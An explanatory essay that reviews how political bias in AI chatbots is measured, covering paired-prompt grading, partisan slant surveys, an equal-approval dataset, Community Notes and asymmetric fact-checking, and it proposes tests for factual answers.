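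Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares how a model treats opposite requests. It uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, such as a request for an essay in favour of a policy and a request for one against it. According to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chooses between "A is better", "B is better" and "similarly helpful". A pair passes if the grader gives "similarly helpful" a probability above one half. The grader separately scores refusals and how far each reply acknowledges the other side.

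Gemini 2.5 Pro passed on 97 per cent of pairs, Grok 4 on 96, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94, GPT-5 on 89 and Llama 4 on 66. Anthropic used its own model to grade its models, which could raise suspicions of bias, so it had GPT-5 regrade a sample. The two graders agreed 92 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for people on a similar task.

That sounds better than it is, because most pairs pass and two careless graders would often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that allows for this, was 0.55. It is defined as

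κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement),

so a kappa of 0.55 with 92 per cent agreement implies that chance alone would have produced about 82 per cent. Two models may also agree because they share a bias. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models also recognised "Far Left" content more often than "Far Right" content (19.2 against 2.0 per cent). Labelling news is a different task from comparing essays, but the result is a reason to include human graders from both sides.

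The paired method can penalize accurate answers to factual questions, because the grader checks whether both replies give similarly strong evidence. Suppose one prompt asks what research supports the claim that humans are warming the planet, and the other asks for research supporting the claim that they aren't. An honest model will give much stronger evidence in the first reply, and the grader could mark the pair as uneven. Accuracy is a grading criterion for explanations, analysis and advice, but not for arguments or creative writing, and two equally inaccurate replies could still count as similarly helpful.

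The measure of opposing perspectives has the same problem. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the model acknowledged opposing views in 75.8 per cent of its replies in the consumer app, up from 59.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8. This is probably an improvement in an essay about taxes, but adding an opposing view to a reply about whether vaccines cause autism would be false balance.

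### When people judge the slant

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall let ordinary readers decide what counts as slanted. They put 30 political questions to 24 models and showed people pairs of anonymous answers. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations by 10,007 Americans. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. On 18 of the 30 questions, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Telling a model to be neutral made its answers seem less slanted, especially to Republicans.

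The Democrats' ratings are the most persuasive evidence here, because they had no partisan reason to complain. But an answer can seem slanted without being wrong. Someone who is sure that murders are at a record high will probably see a correct denial as slanted. The three researchers doubt that this explains their results, since their topics were mostly trade-offs between values that facts can't resolve. That is a good defence of their own study, but it wouldn't apply if someone used the same method on climate science or election results.

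Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, reused their questions for the Washington Post but limited answers to 30 words. A reporter marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the results:

| Model | Answers with only left-leaning positions |
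|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya (from the right-wing site Gab) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

GPT-5.5 gave only right-leaning positions in one answer, and Gemini never did. OpenAI and Google told Schaul that they couldn't reproduce the one-sided answers, although the Post had asked every question five times and found the pattern fairly stable. Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more room for context. The word limit must have made balance harder, but it can't fully explain the one-sided answers, because 93 per cent of Gemini's answers included both sides.

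A high score on this test doesn't always reflect well on a model. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for using the US military to conquer territory for its resources. The Decoder also notes that some of the right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus or human rights.

If the test included purely factual questions, accurate answers would often count as one-sided. "Yes, humans are the main cause of warming" would count as left-leaning, and "No, coal kills far more people than nuclear power" might count as right-leaning. A model could improve its score by adding a denial of each claim. Hall told Schaul that chatbots can simply answer questions with a known factual answer, but that most political questions also require people to add their values.

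### Approval from both sides

Stray and colleagues measured approval instead of slant, because an answer can avoid slant and still satisfy nobody, as a refusal often does. A reply is on the Pareto frontier if no other reply would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. They define the neutral reply as the one on this frontier with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval, |*s*₁ − *s*₂|, and call this maximum equal approval.

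Their dataset, PARETO, covers 20 issues that divide Americans, such as abortion, gun control and immigration. For each issue they took ten prompts from Reddit posts, ranging from strongly for to strongly against. Five models answered in their usual way. GPT-5.4 also wrote a reply for each side and a balanced one. Each of the 7,434 participants stated a position on four issues, read one reply on each without knowing which model had written it, and rated it on seven statements. These are the average scores for "I approve of this AI response", from 0 to 1:

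| Reply | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues on which it came closest to maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
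| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |

The average gap for the balanced replies was 0.01, well within Stray and colleagues' upper limit of 5 per cent. Both groups approved of balanced replies only slightly less than replies that argued their own side. Conservatives' approval fell from 0.74 to 0.68 and liberals' from 0.75 to 0.69, a drop of about 8 per cent for each.

Grok's default replies show why the definition needs the frontier as well as the gap. Their average gap was equally small, but on 19 of the 20 issues another reply pleased one side more without pleasing the other less. The average also obscures differences between issues, since Grok's replies pleased liberals more on abortion and conservatives more on deportation.

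The drop in approval for balanced replies also varied. Conservatives' approval of the balanced reply on abortion was 26 per cent lower than their approval of a reply on their side. For liberals, the equivalent drop on cutting police funding was 14 per cent. Some people objected to hearing the other side at all. One participant wrote about school vouchers that there "are not two sides of this coin".

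Hall told Schaul that people in his study preferred neutral answers even to ones that matched their party, but the PARETO participants gave the highest approval to answers that took their own side. The results may differ because Hall's participants compared two answers directly, which makes an omission easier to notice, while PARETO's saw one answer per issue. The PARETO participants also rated answers that took their side as at least as fair as balanced ones, whose fairness scores were up to 2 per cent lower on average. Asking people whether an answer is fair is therefore a poor way to detect bias in their favour.

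### Applying the rule to a settled fact

All 20 issues in PARETO depend on value judgments. Stray and colleagues deliberately left out purely factual questions, so their results don't support writing a paragraph for each side on whether the planet is warming.

Things could go wrong if a developer ignored this limit. In an invented example, a user asks whether murders are at a record high, and the murder rates are the same as before.

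| Reply | Approval from people who believe in the record | Approval from people who don't | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No. The rate was 6, compared with 9 in 1993." | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| "Crime is complicated, and people see it differently." | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| "Yes, murders are at a record high." | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

All three replies are on the frontier, and the vague one has the smallest gap, so the rule selects it. Stray and colleagues also consider a version that selects the reply whose lower score is highest, which gives the same result.

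The accurate reply replaces the vague one only if the people it contradicts approve of it at least as much as the vague one. If its score with them rose from 0.40 to 0.62, it would equal the vague reply's score with that group and exceed it with the other side, so the vague reply would no longer be on the frontier. This could happen. Stray and colleagues expect readers to penalize misleading arguments, and participants who disliked a reply often complained of generic talking points. Partisans also tend to accept corrections in experiments, as Nyhan and colleagues found with Trump's supporters. But people can accept a correction and still dislike the chatbot that made it.

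Some evidence comes from Community Notes, a feature of the social network X (formerly Twitter). Users write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other users rate them. In simplified form, X's algorithm models the rating that user *u* gives to note *n* as

rating = *m* + *a*ᵤ + *b*ₙ + *v*ᵤ × *v*ₙ.

Here *m* is the average rating, *a*ᵤ is how generously the user rates notes, and *v*ᵤ × *v*ₙ is how well the note suits the user's viewpoint. The remaining term, *b*ₙ, is the note's appeal across viewpoints, and X generally shows a note to everyone only if *b*ₙ is high enough.

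Requiring approval from both sides before X shows a note to all users seems to keep out false notes, but it also blocks many accurate ones. In a 2024 study in *JAMA*, researchers judged 97.5 per cent of a sample of 205 approved notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be entirely accurate. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, looked at 283 misleading posts about American elections for which users had proposed accurate notes, and found that in 74 per cent of cases X hadn't shown a note to all users. The group chose the posts itself and is a long-standing critic of X, so the exact figure is uncertain.

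Another problem is deciding who counts as a side. Stray and colleagues suggest that a position should be represented when enough people hold it. If an answer has room for three positions, for instance, any third of the population that shares a view would be entitled to have it included. This is reasonable in a debate about taxes, but on a question of fact it would give a false claim a place in the answer once enough people believed it.

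### Equal treatment and unequal corrections

A critic might ignore the wording of a chatbot's replies and count how often it corrects each side. If side A makes 70 false claims and side B makes 30, a chatbot that catches 90 per cent of each will correct side A 63 times and side B 27 times.

| | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 70 | 30 |
| Corrections when it catches 90% of each | 63 | 27 |
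| False claims that pass | 7 | 3 |
| False claims that pass if each side gets 27 corrections | 43 | 3 |

A's supporters could complain that the chatbot corrects them more than twice as often as B's. But if it corrected each side 27 times, it would catch only 39 per cent of A's false claims, compared with 90 per cent of B's.

The totals don't prove that the chatbot is fair, either. If each side had made 70 false claims, a biased chatbot that corrected 90 per cent of A's and 39 per cent of B's would have produced the same totals, 63 and 27. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to count each side's false claims, and both sides have to trust the count.

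In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues studied 9,000 Twitter users. Before the 2020 election, half had shared a hashtag supporting Trump and half had shared one supporting Biden. By July 2021 Twitter had suspended 19.6 per cent of the first group and 4.5 per cent of the second. The first group had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites, so suspending users for sharing such links, regardless of their politics, would have affected more Trump supporters. This doesn't show that Twitter's actual policy was neutral, because Twitter suspended people for other reasons too, and a low-quality site can publish a true story.

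Because conservatives may object that the people who rate news sites are mostly liberal, Mosleh and colleagues repeated the analysis with ratings from politically balanced groups of laypeople, and then from Republicans alone. The difference remained. Jennifer Allen and colleagues reported in 2021 that small, politically balanced groups of laypeople agreed with professional fact-checkers about as well as the fact-checkers agreed with one another.

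In 2025 Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand used X's Community Notes as a further check, because a note needs support from people who usually disagree. Of the posts that users had flagged as misleading, 2.3 times as many were by Republicans as by Democrats.

A balanced panel addresses bias among the judges, but bias in the choice of claims is harder to remove. Professional fact-checkers choose which claims to examine, and users of Community Notes choose which posts to write about. If they look harder at one side, they will find more errors there even if every verdict is right. A better study would draw claims at random from each side before anyone checked them. The difference between the sides could also shrink or reverse on another subject or in another period, and the people who ask chatbots about politics may not resemble those who post about it on X. Developers can therefore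 expect a fair chatbot to correct one side more than the other, but they shouldn't assume they know which side.

### Whether training for truth moves a model to the left

If one side made more false claims, training a model to be truthful might make it look partisan. In 2024 Suyash Fulay and colleagues trained reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training, on true and false statements about science and everyday facts. They then used these models to score pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning. The models tended to give the left-leaning statement a higher score. This tendency was strongest on climate, energy and labour unions, and was weak or reversed on taxes and the death penalty.

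The experiment can't show that the truth leans left, because many of the political statements said what the government should do, and such statements are not true or false. Reward models trained on ordinary human preferences had a similar lean, so the truthfulness data may not have been the main cause. The lean may also come from the language models that reward models are built on. Brian Christian and colleagues reported in 2026 that reward models inherit differences in values from those models.

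More recent results suggest that accuracy and even-handedness can improve together. In its system card, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 was more even-handed and more accurate overall than Opus 4.8, although it invented facts slightly more often. These are the company's own measurements, and much else changed between the two models.

### Two tests for factual answers

Many replies contain both a fact and a question of value, so a test should score the two separately. In a reply about crime, for example, approval from both sides is a sensible measure for the part on whether a city should pay for night patrols, but two other tests would work better for the part on murder rates.

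The first test checks whether every user gets the same facts. Testers choose claims that the evidence has settled and ask the chatbot about each one as a conservative, as a liberal and as someone who reveals no politics. They then object to the answer and ask again. Timoneda's audit did part of this for climate change. Graders who can't see the user's politics record which facts each reply gives and how confidently it states them, then compare the replies with the evidence. The chatbot fails if it is wrong, or if its accuracy, confidence or choice of important facts depends on who asked.

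The second test checks whether the chatbot treats both sides' errors alike. Testers pair false claims that appeal to opposite sides, such as "fraud changed the result in 2020" and "Russian hackers changed the vote totals in 2016". The chatbot should correct both equally often and equally plainly, and lecture no more in one reply than in the other. Testers should report the correction rate for each side as well as the difference, since a chatbot that corrected only 10 per cent of each side's errors would treat the sides equally but be nearly useless. They should also include true claims that are unwelcome to each side, such as that nuclear power causes few deaths and that humans are causing global warming, to detect a chatbot that contradicts every claim.

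The second test needs a lot of claims. If a chatbot really corrects 90 per cent of errors on both sides and testers use *n* independent claims from each, the standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ *n*).

With 100 claims per side, the standard error of the gap is 4.2 percentage points, so a gap of up to about 8 points could easily be chance. With 1,000 per side, that threshold falls to between 2 and 3 points.

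Finding fair pairs of errors, one from each political side, is harder than finding enough pairs. One error may be further from the truth than the other, or so well known that developers have specifically trained the model to correct it. Testers could let each side nominate the other's errors, and include a claim only if a politically mixed panel that has seen the evidence agrees it is false. This would make the test harder to dismiss as partisan, but it would exclude any claim that the evidence settles but that splits the panel along party lines. Testers would need to keep those claims in a separate set, chosen on the evidence alone, because they are the ones on which a chatbot is under the most pressure to abandon the accurate answer.
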